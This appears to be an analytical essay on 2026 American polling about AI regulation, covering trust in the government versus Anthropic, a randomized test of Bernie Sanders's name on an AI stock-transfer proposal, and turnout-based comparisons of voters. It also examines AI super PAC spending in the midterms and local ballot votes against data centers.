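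While the two models were still offline, Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. If anything, the wording favored the companies, because only their answer included a reason (that they "understand the technology better than regulators"). Even with Donald Trump as president, Democrats were about as likely as Republicans to choose the government (53% and 52%).

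The share of adults who would give the government the final say, 49%, is far below the 81% who would let it block a risky system. At least 32% of adults supported that power but did not give the government the final say. Most of the gap seems to come from people who answered "not sure", since 77% of those who took a side chose the government.

Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of the disputed model. Most (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

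In its June report, Verasight turned this result into a headline that Americans trust the government to judge a model's safety "twice as much as they trust Anthropic". The ratio is correct, but only 44% of adults picked a side, with 30% trusting the government more and 14% trusting Anthropic more. The government's lead is too large to be chance, but most adults did not say they trusted it more. A later Verasight summary gives the 30% and 14% as results "among the rest", when both are percentages of the whole sample.

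Anthropic was also much less familiar than its opponent, the US government. In the same survey, 51% of adults had heard of Claude, the company's chatbot, and about 9% had used it in the past month. Party loyalty probably affected the answers too, since Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, though Democrats also leaned toward it.

Voters could prefer Anthropic without opposing government control, because the company itself wrote that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments". It objected that the order had not followed a fair and transparent legal process. A voter could support all three rules in the table and still think the government had handled this case badly.

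Public sympathies were different in an earlier dispute, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic over its limits on the military use of its models. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a 25 February Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults. In it, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, for example by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

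In February the company wanted more restrictions than the government did, and in June the government wanted more than the company. People may favor whichever side is more cautious, which would explain both results. This is a guess, because the June question about the final say did not specify which side wanted to be more careful. The March Verasight survey is also some evidence against it, since 59% of adults agreed that AI companies should make their technology available to the military, though some may have wanted limits on how the military could use it.

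The February survey offered a longer list of institutions, and even the one most trusted to make decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics review board, had only 22%. The military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% of respondents did not know whom to trust.

### Who proposes the rules

AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry, and many people doubt their motives. In Verasight's June survey, 43% said these proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favoring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% said the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 15% thought both motives were equally strong and 33% were unsure.

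This suspicion could matter even when people like the rule. Anthropic and 81% of adults support giving the government power to block unsafe systems, but some of those adults might like the idea less if they knew that an AI company backed it. The survey didn't test this, but it did test how people respond when they learn that a particular politician backs a proposal.

On 18 June, the day the interviews began, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office describes a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in stock. A public fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to everyone in the country, and an independent commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public.

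The pollster randomly split the sample in two. One half, 841 people, read that "Senator Bernie Sanders" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The other 849 read the same sentence with "a Senator" instead of his name. Because the split was random, the name is the only systematic difference between the groups.

The proposal had 69% support without the name and 64% with it. That 5-point drop could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about ±5 points after allowing for weighting. Support among Republicans fell more, from 59% to 48%. If about a third of each group were Republicans, the margin of error on that 11-point drop is about ±10 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

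Sanders's name also seems to have moved people away from "somewhat support," which fell from 48% to 40%. Strong support and strong opposition each rose by 3 points, which is small enough to be chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if many people had no firm opinion on the policy and used their opinion of Sanders instead. Political scientists call a name used this way a partisan cue.

Some subgroups don't fit this explanation. Support fell by 12 points among adults under 30, who have usually liked Sanders, and did not change among those aged 30 to 49. These groups are small, and the odd result among young adults is a reason to be cautious about the Republican figure too.

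Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in most polls on AI rules, which don't name a sponsor for the proposals they describe. A real bill has a sponsor, and its opponents will make sure voters know who it is. Republicans went from a clear majority in favor of the stock transfer to an almost even split after reading two extra words that named the sponsor. Support for safety tests might hold up better, because a test doesn't take anyone's property and neither party is known for the idea. The experiment can't show whether it would, because it tested only one politician and one unusually radical policy. Trump's name might have the opposite effect, winning over Republicans and putting off Democrats.

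The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, an article about the 69% result, attributes it to a survey of 1,690 adults, but the figure comes from only the 849 who did not see the senator's name. The article cautions that the survey's wording may have affected the result. The question did not mention any cost to shareholders, who would lose half their stake, or any effect on investment.

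### Seven policies on one list

Support looks much lower when people choose from a list. For Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults surveyed from 3 to 8 June saw seven ideas and checked all those they would ask their state or federal policymakers to adopt.

| Policy | Share who checked it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centers to pay all Americans a dividend | 39.9% |
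| Provide free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Make unemployment benefits easier to get | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks for data centers | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan repayments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

No policy reached 40%, but an unchecked box doesn't always mean opposition. It can also mean that the person had no opinion or stopped reading after finding two policies they liked. The percentages add up to about 200%, so people checked about two boxes each on average. Someone who mildly liked five policies might have checked only their two favorites, but would have supported all five if asked to "support" or "oppose" each one separately.

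Taxing AI companies to pay a dividend, the most popular idea on the list, got 39.9%. The Sanders proposal, which would also take money from AI companies and share it with the public, got 69% as a single question in the same month and from the same panel. The policies are not identical, so the question format may not account for all of the 29-point gap, but it probably accounts for much of it. Support for such a policy depends on how much competition there is for voters' attention, and many other issues would compete for it in politics.

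The top four policies are too close together to rank with confidence. None of the seven is about safety tests, disclosure or outside review, so we can't tell from the list whether people would prefer those rules to retraining or a dividend. Only the ban restricts AI itself, and 17.7% is a surprisingly high share for a ban on all use of a technology, given that 49% of adults use AI chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Some people may have chosen the ban to show how strongly they feel, without expecting or even wanting police to enforce it.

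Only 8.7% chose "do nothing", but the rest divided their choices among very different remedies, most of them about jobs and money.

### Confidence in the government

People who agree on a rule may still doubt that the government can enforce it. In February 2026, 67% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried and colleagues). By comparison, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

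The overall change was small because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. The share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second, so confidence seems to depend heavily on whether a person's own party holds the White House. The parties probably switched places early in Trump's term. The Next Web cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after he returned to office, in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI.

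However, a majority in both parties lacked confidence in 2026, so partisanship is only part of the problem. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* similarly reports that two-thirds of Americans in a June poll did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI, though Republicans were divided.

These results can be consistent with the June survey, even though respondents there chose the government over Anthropic by two to one. People who distrust both can still say which they distrust less. They can also want the government to have the final say while expecting it to use that power badly.

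Pew measured how well people expect the government to regulate AI, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether it has done enough so far. In June and July, 68% said it had done too little, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The share saying "too little" had been 65% in February and March, a difference that could be due to chance. Democrats were the most likely to say "too little", at 80%, but 58% of Republicans also said so.

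Democrats are therefore the most supportive of more regulation and the least confident in the government that would carry it out. They may have lost confidence because the government has done so little, in which case a strong new law might restore it. Or they may distrust the people in charge and would not trust them with more power over AI. The speed of the change after the 2024 election suggests the second reason, although both could be true. That distrust may also be part of the appeal of independent evaluators, who at least in theory do not change with the president.

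In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78% of adults said they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI.

### How far the agreement extends

Voters in both parties agree on a few specific rules as well as on "regulation" in general. Large majorities in each party want companies to test their most powerful systems before release, let outsiders check them, and publish the results. A legislator could propose these rules at fairly low political risk, at least until the bill became identified with one party.

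Agreement is weaker on who should be in charge, including whether it should be the federal government or the states. In the February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Yet only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute poll would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them keep their own rules indefinitely. Most voters would accept state rules for now, but they disagree on what should happen to those rules once a federal law exists.

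## Whether active voters differ from everyone else

Verasight claims that polls of the general public understate the pressure on politicians. That claim depends on active voters wanting more regulation than other people do. Verasight supports this by comparing respondents according to the turnout recorded in the voter file.

Verasight's "non-voters" are registered voters with no vote recorded in the file for November 2024. Some of them probably registered after that election. A dash in the table marks a comparison that Verasight leaves out of the text of its report.

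| Answer | Voted in November 2024 | Did not | Voted in a 2024 primary | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI significantly | 59% | 50% | 71% | – |
| AI's benefits outweigh its harms | 47% | 52% | 47% | 50% |
| AI's harms *significantly* outweigh its benefits | 25% | 18% | – | – |
| AI will increase unemployment | 78% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| AI companies primarily responsible for safety | – | – | 37% | 46% |
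| Independent body primarily responsible for safety | – | – | 31% | 23% |

### Which gaps are larger than chance

The report does not give the size of these groups, but it can be estimated from the percentages. If x is the share of the sample that did not vote in November 2024, then 59(1 − x) + 50x must equal the overall 57, which makes x about 22%. The same calculation gives 20% from the answers on benefits and 29% from those on significant harm. These estimates are rough because Verasight rounds its percentages, and any share between 14% and 33% would fit the rounded figures. A fifth of the sample would be about 600 people.

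Judging from the answers on company responsibility, primary voters make up a third of the sample, or about 950 people. With the other questions included, the share could be as high as 44%.

The margin of error on a gap between two groups depends on the size of both:

margin = 1.96 × √( d × p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here d is the design effect, p is the overall share giving the answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 2,240 voters, 600 non-voters and the design effect of 1.4 estimated earlier, the margin on the regulation gap is about ±5.3 points. The 9-point gap is clearly larger. It would still exceed the margin if Verasight had interviewed only 400 non-voters and given them extra weight, which would make the margin about ±6 points.

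The 5-point gap on benefits is borderline, falling just within a margin of error of ±5.3 points. However, Verasight reports design effects of only 1.12 to 1.33 for the registered voters it supplied to the 2025 Voter Poll. A design effect of 1.12 would reduce the margin to ±4.7 points, putting the gap just outside it. The evidence for a difference in strong feeling is firmer, because voters and non-voters differ by 7 points on significant harm, where the margin is about ±4.5.

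The margin of error for the difference between primary voters and everyone else is about ±4.6 points. The 3-point gap on benefits could easily be due to chance, but the 8- and 9-point gaps on who is responsible for safety probably are not.

### Whom the 71% describes

Verasight writes that "among primary voters specifically", 71% want significant regulation. If that covers everyone who voted in a primary, and they are a third of the sample, support among the other registered voters must be about 50% for the overall figure to be 57%. Support would also be about 50% among people who voted in November 2024 but skipped the primaries, the same as among those who did not vote at all, so primary voters would account for nearly all of the gap in support between voters and nonvoters.

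It would be strange for primary voters to be 21 points more in favor of significant regulation than other registered voters, since the two groups differ by only 3 points on whether AI does more good than harm and by 1 point on unemployment. Subtracting the other answers also suggests that about 28% of primary voters chose the government as primarily responsible for safety, compared with 27% of the rest.

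The 71% may instead describe only Democratic primary voters. The figure appears right after a comparison of the parties, and Verasight says at the end of the report that "the Democratic primary electorate is especially pro-regulation" without giving another figure for it. Verasight also calls the 71% the highest of any group in the survey. If it were the average for both parties' primary voters, and the Democrats among them were especially pro-regulation, the Democrats' figure would have to be higher than 71%, which would contradict that claim. But Verasight may have ranked only groups defined by a single trait, in which case there is no contradiction.

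The next table shows both possibilities, calculated from the rounded figures. The calculations assume that everyone who voted in a primary also voted in November. Those for the last column also assume that the two parties had the same number of primary voters and that Republican primary voters gave the same answers as other Republicans.

| Group, with its estimated share of the sample | Want significant regulation, if 71% covers all primary voters | Want significant regulation, if 71% covers Democratic primary voters |
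|---|---|---|
| Did not vote in November 2024 (22%) | 50% | 50% |
| Voted in November only (44%) | 50% | 56% |
| Voted in a primary (33%) | 71% | 63% |

Support rises steadily with turnout in the last column, which fits Verasight's remark that more politically engaged people are more likely to favor regulation. Apart from the literal wording, which favors the middle column, the evidence favors the last one. The report's text does not settle which column is right, so the 71% is the least certain of its main figures.

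The sample also seems to contain too many primary voters. IVN's *New Report Finds Universal Vote at Home States Nearly Double Turnout* (2025) puts turnout in the 2024 primaries at 44 million of an estimated 235 million eligible citizens. Turnout was 34% of registered voters in states that mail every voter a ballot and 19% in the other states. Those rates imply that about 22% of registered voters took part nationwide, compared with a third or more of Verasight's sample. People who join survey panels may be more interested in politics than other registered voters, or the two sources may count different primaries. If primary voters made up 22% of the sample, the overall 57% would fall to about 55% or 56%.

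### Whether age or party explains the gap

Older people vote more, but age alone doesn't explain the 9-point gap in support between voters and non-voters. In the March survey, support for significant regulation ranged from 53% among Verasight's respondents aged 30 to 49 to 60% among those aged 65 and over. Even if every voter had come from the oldest group and every non-voter from the group aged 30 to 49, the gap would have been only 7 points.

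Party affiliation alone could not explain the gap either. Support for significant regulation is 11 or 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans and independents, so party would account for a 9-point gap only if the share of Democrats were about 80 points higher among voters than among non-voters.

Real electorates differ much less. In an April 2026 national poll, Marquette Law School asked adults whether they would vote in the November congressional elections. Among those under 30, 27% were absolutely certain to vote, compared with 76% of those aged 60 and over. The share was 70% among Democrats and 57% among Republicans, counting people who lean toward a party as members of it.

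A rough calculation from those turnout figures and Verasight's percentages suggests that age would make people who are certain to vote about 2 points more supportive of significant regulation than other adults, and that party would add 2 or 3 points. Together they would account for about half of the 9-point difference. That share is probably too high, because Democrats were unusually eager to vote in 2026, with a Republican in the White House, while Verasight's groups are based on turnout in 2024.

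Age and education make voters' more negative view of AI harder to explain. Voters tend to be older, and older adults are more positive about AI than young ones. By the same rough calculation, age alone should make likely voters about 3 points more favorable to AI, while party should make them about 1 point less favorable. College graduates also vote more and like AI better than other people. If the 5-point gap on benefits is real, it would probably be larger between voters and non-voters of the same age and education.

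Interest in politics may partly explain the gap. In the Marquette poll, 51% of registered voters followed politics most of the time, compared with 20% of people who were not registered. People who follow politics have heard more of the arguments about AI. They may also have more faith in laws of any kind, in which case voters would also want stricter rules for airlines and drug companies. Verasight asked about seven other industries but gives no results by turnout for them, so its report cannot show whether the gap has anything to do with AI in particular.

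### How far polls of all adults mislead

Registered voters and all adults gave nearly the same answers, so the turnout gap barely affects the overall results. Support for significant regulation is only 3 points higher among people who voted in November 2024 than among all adults.

The difference is small partly because non-voters are a minority of the sample and half of them also want significant regulation. Adults outside the registered sample do not seem much opposed either. If the April respondents are a subset of the March ones, about 53% of the remaining 1,006 adults wanted significant regulation, although rounding could move that figure by about 3 points.

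Midterm voters are a narrower group than presidential election voters. Marquette Law School (2026) found that Democrats led the race for Congress by 4 points among registered voters and by 10 points among those certain to vote. That shift matters a great deal for who wins, but applying Verasight's party figures to both groups puts support for significant regulation less than a point higher among certain voters than among registered voters.

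Ordinary polls show plenty of demand for AI regulation. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent.

Verasight's argument is stronger for primaries. Support for significant regulation is about 7 or 15 points higher among primary voters than among all adults, depending on what the 71% refers to. But if that figure is for Democrats only, the report gives a Republican legislator worried about a primary challenge no evidence that Republican primary voters want more regulation than other Republicans do.

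### Broad agreement and a partisan edge

Verasight describes support for regulation as broad and the partisan edge as "large". Both descriptions fit because they refer to different answers. In the March survey, 92% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans wanted significant or some regulation, but the parties were 14 points apart on significant regulation alone. That gap was 11 points among registered voters in April.

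The 11-point edge on AI is modest compared with the partisan gaps in the Marquette poll. Democrats and Republicans in that poll were 35 points apart on a special tax on billionaires and 14 points apart on whether the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits.

A 2025 poll of Americans produced almost the same numbers. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, reports that 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The researchers describe the parties as "of one mind". Party had no significant effect after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that controlling for one removes much of the other's effect, so the result does not show that a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would be equally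 likely to agree.

Other polls of voters show that the party gap can grow or even reverse depending on the question. In the Center Square poll of June 2026, which Columbia Gorge News (2026) also published, Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to say there was too little regulation. The poll included 1,013 Democrats and 915 Republicans, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But in the Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call light regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%. That 6-point difference could be due to chance in a sample of that size, but it is still far from what the Center Square result would suggest, especially since the question warned that strict rules might help China.

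The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey in February and March supports the idea that Republicans take "too little regulation" as a complaint about their own party's administration. In that survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked how Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation as president, 73% of Democrats said better than Trump and 68% of Republicans said worse. The Program for Public Consultation asked about a specific rule instead, and 76% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favored requiring companies to disclose on request how they had trained AI that makes important decisions.

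Party matters less for how people see AI itself. The table shows the differences in the April poll. The education columns compare college graduates with people who have a high school education or less.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Men | Women | College | High school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh harms | 43% | 53% | 54% | 44% | 54% | 43% |
| AI will improve my daily life | 48% | 53% | 57% | 45% | 59% | 44% |
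| AI will increase unemployment | 81% | 74% | 76% | 80% | – | – |

The gap on daily life is 15 points by education and 12 by gender, but only 5 by party. Verasight suggests that this may reflect the kinds of work AI is likely to affect. People without a college education are also more likely than graduates to agree *strongly* that AI will increase unemployment (39% compared with 30%), though the two groups are about equally likely to agree overall.

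Women are more negative than men on all three questions. The report does not break down the answers on regulation by gender or education, so it does not show whether women also want stricter rules or whether graduates, who expect more from AI, want looser ones.

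## Whether voters and lawmakers acted on it

Politicians can safely ignore a view that nine in ten voters hold if few of those voters would change their vote over it. Each voter has one vote in a race and must weigh AI against prices, the war with Iran, abortion and the candidates' parties. Many voters don't know where the candidates stand on AI, and if both candidates favor some rules, voters have no reason to prefer either one on that issue.

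A rough calculation shows why issue priority matters. Suppose 4% of voters count AI among their two most important issues, which is close to what polls found in 2026. If half of them already opposed a candidate, the candidate could lose only the other half, or 2% of all voters. Each voter who switches to the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would move by at most 4 points. That could decide a close race, but most congressional seats are not that close, and some of the 2% would stay loyal or never learn the candidate's position.

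### How AI ranks against other issues

AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in early 2026, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. It had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, though evidently from a very low position.

The news outlet Puck regularly asks likely voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. Interviews for its *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) ended on 20 April, the day Verasight published its report. Of 1,012 voters, 1% put AI first and 2% second. The results were nearly the same in Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), based on interviews from 11 to 14 June.

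| Named as one of the two biggest issues | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 46% | 46% |
| Political corruption | 29% | 29% |
| Jobs and the economy | 23% | 23% |
| Immigration | 13% | 14% |
| Artificial intelligence | 3% | 4% |
| Abortion | 2% | 2% |
| Gun rights | 1% | 2% |

The 1-point rise for AI is well within the margin of error. Yet voters' opinion of AI seems to have worsened between the same two polls. The share who thought it would be more harmful than helpful for humanity rose from 37% to 43%, slightly more than chance would easily explain. In June, 68% of these voters supported a law to keep children under about 16 from using AI, but hardly any considered AI one of the country's main problems.

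An issue can rank low with voters and still hurt politicians. Abortion and gun rights ranked even lower than AI, yet both have ended careers, because some voters will never support a candidate on the wrong side and organized groups make sure those voters know which side that is. Few voters felt that strongly about AI in 2026, though the super PACs were trying to build such groups.

Some concern about AI may also be counted under other headings in the ranking. Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a rigged economy. Someone who fears losing work to a chatbot could reasonably choose "jobs and the economy" from Puck's list. But that voter probably wants help for workers more than safety tests for new models, so counting such answers as concern about AI would not necessarily show more support for the rules in Verasight's polls.

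Far more people express concern about AI when a poll doesn't make them choose between it and other issues. In the Fox News poll reported by Balara, 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In March, 79% told Blue Rose Research that they were concerned about the government having no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. These respondents may be sincere, since one person can find 20 problems urgent but can choose only two in Puck's poll.

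Naming a worry in a survey question seems to increase it. In the Blue Rose survey, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing one in the next year for any reason. If everyone answered consistently, the first number could not be higher than the second. Mentioning AI apparently made job loss easier to imagine, and asking how urgent it is to regulate AI probably has a similar effect.

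### What the AI super PACs wanted

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

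AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who takes the figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of it went to primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on primaries at $50.7 million, based on an analysis of federal records for The Intercept. About two-fifths of that was spent for or against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York's 12th district.

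It is harder to establish how much each network spent. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million on races by 22 June, according to WYSU, which would leave no more than about $27 million of the primary total for Public First. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its bank balance fell by a similar amount, from $31 million in July, as Axios reported, to just over $20 million at the end of the cycle. It also spent outside congressional races, for example on a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

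In Bores's primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation, though the industry could still count Bores's loss as a win. Lasher had been the favorite and had received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026).

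Leading the Future's earlier successes are no better as evidence of what voters think about AI. The group claimed victories in primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, and its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it backed "pro-innovation candidates" who understood the need for national rules. But the network's ad for one of them, the Texas Republican Chris Gober, described him as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that the ad did not explicitly mention AI. It mentioned only Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". Viewers who liked the ad were voting for a Trump supporter, and few can have known that an AI group had paid for it.

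These victories could still influence lawmakers. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates considering a position on AI. A legislator who has watched a colleague face $8 million of attack ads may stay quiet about safety rules, even if voters would approve of the rules and the ads never mention them. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who wanted such rules were "far from silenced" after the June primaries.

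### How their candidates did in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and the AI super PACs did badly in close races. The competitive race they spent the most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where they backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending there at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

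White's widely quoted total of $250 million combines AI money with money from the cryptocurrency industry, which has its own super PACs and wants different laws. The side backed by either industry lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the following morning. White counts $74.7 million spent on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single race, the Ohio Senate contest won by Sherrod Brown. AI groups spent about $7 million of the losing total, or about a tenth.

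Nine of the 12 races involved AI money, some of it spent only in the primary. The table leaves out the crypto money in these races.

| Race | AI money | Aim | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million, mainly Leading the Future | For the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000, Public First (primary) | For the Republican | Democrat |
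| Maine, Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000, Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000, including Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000, Leading the Future (primary) | For the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000, Guardrails Alliance | Against the Republican | Democrat |
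| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000, Public First | Against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000, Public First (primary) | For the Republican | Republican |

White describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group and the Guardrails Alliance as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation. In Colorado, the Democrat also received $977,000 of support in the primary from a super PAC funded by a crypto billionaire that campaigns mainly for AI regulation. Such groups are one reason tallies of AI money differ.

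The AI groups' candidates won easily in safe seats, as they would have without help. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party. Sledge estimates that just 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

### Two ways to keep score

The crypto network Fairshake achieved a high success rate in the midterms mostly by backing candidates who were already favored to win. After the election, its spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards friendly politicians and makes the network look powerful.

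The AI networks also favored likely winners, mostly supporting incumbents, according to Fortune. This can make sense, because a representative who was never in danger of losing can still be grateful, and votes in Congress count the same whatever the margin in the district. The $10 million Leading the Future spent in the autumn may therefore prove well spent, but it isn't evidence that voters agree with the group about AI.

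Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, although some of its own candidates had also lost. Before the election, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen had told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and AI systems that might take jobs. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

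Claypool and others think the networks avoided contested races because they noticed the public mood. That is plausible, since the networks' spending dropped sharply after Bores's primary. But a network that wants grateful incumbents would also choose safe seats in the autumn, whatever voters thought of AI. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate money in elections, so it has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

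### Whether AI cost them the races

The AI-backed Republicans might have lost regardless of AI, because the national climate strongly favored Democrats in 2026. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the climate was slightly more than four points better for Democrats than public information had suggested. A Republican who looked safe enough to be worth backing in October could therefore lose in November even if voters' feelings about AI hadn't changed.

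South Carolina is the strongest case for an AI effect, because of both the money and the nickname. Donald Trump carried the state by about 18 points in 2024, so Andrews needed a swing of about that size, but Democrats made gains that large elsewhere. *RE* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a group that supports Democratic candidates, reports that its candidates gained 25.5 points on the 2024 results in the Texas Senate race and 21 in the Kansas one. White lists only $81,000 of AI money in Kansas and none in Texas. The Bench chose its best results to publish, so they exaggerate the typical swing, but they show that a Republican could lose a very safe state without millions of dollars from the AI industry.

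The table above provides another test. If voters had punished candidates for being close to AI companies that oppose regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan reports that, in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. The Democrat won eight of White's nine races, regardless of which AI group had spent money or on whom. Party explains these results almost perfectly. However, nine races are too few to rule out that AI backing shifted the vote by a few points, and voters could only punish a candidate for a donor they had heard of.

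Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026) quotes the New York Times on the conservative group, whose candidates lost almost every high-profile race in Arizona, Nevada and New Hampshire. Its defenders blamed Trump's unpopular war with Iran and pointed out that Republicans without the group's backing lost by similar margins. Comparing the margins of Republicans backed by AI money with those of similar Republicans without it, adjusted for how each place usually votes, would help show whether that money affected the results. An exit poll question about AI rules specifically, separate from data centers and jobs, would also help.

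AI may still have mattered in the campaign. Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that voter anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. Candidates evidently thought so too, since they talked about data centers so much. But an issue can help a campaign without deciding the outcome, and Verasight asked voters about a different issue.

### The votes on data centers

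Data centers are large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. On election day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction, according to the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that voters sided against data centers on 40 of the 41 measures.

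That result is compatible with the polls in which hardly anyone named AI as a top issue, because a ballot measure, unlike an election between candidates, puts a single question to voters. A voter who ranks data centers 30th can vote against one without giving up anything on the other 29 issues. The question is also about a specific place and project. Of the evidence from November, these votes come closest to what a poll measures, although unlike poll answers they had consequences.

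Voters gave mostly local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and connects the votes to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizations. Voters can reject a data center over power bills without having an opinion on whether AI companies should publish their safety tests.

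In Puck's June poll, 62% of likely voters opposed an AI data center in their community, and 53% opposed one for ordinary digital services such as online searches and video. Most of the opposition would therefore exist without AI, which adds about 9 points. Almost as many people (57%) opposed a nuclear power plant, but only 24% opposed an Amazon distribution center, so voters were not simply against all large buildings. They had specific complaints about data centers, with 78% believing that they strain the local power grid too much and 74% that they use too much local water.

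These opinions are also fairly firm. Opposition to an AI data center fell only from 62% to 58% after the pollster showed respondents six arguments for data centers, including tax revenue for schools and thousands of well-paid jobs. But respondents had first judged six statements about possible drawbacks, which may have strengthened their objections.

The 41 places are not a random sample of the country either, because measures like these usually reach the ballot where a project is planned or where residents have already organized against one. The 40 victories are strong evidence about such places but weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

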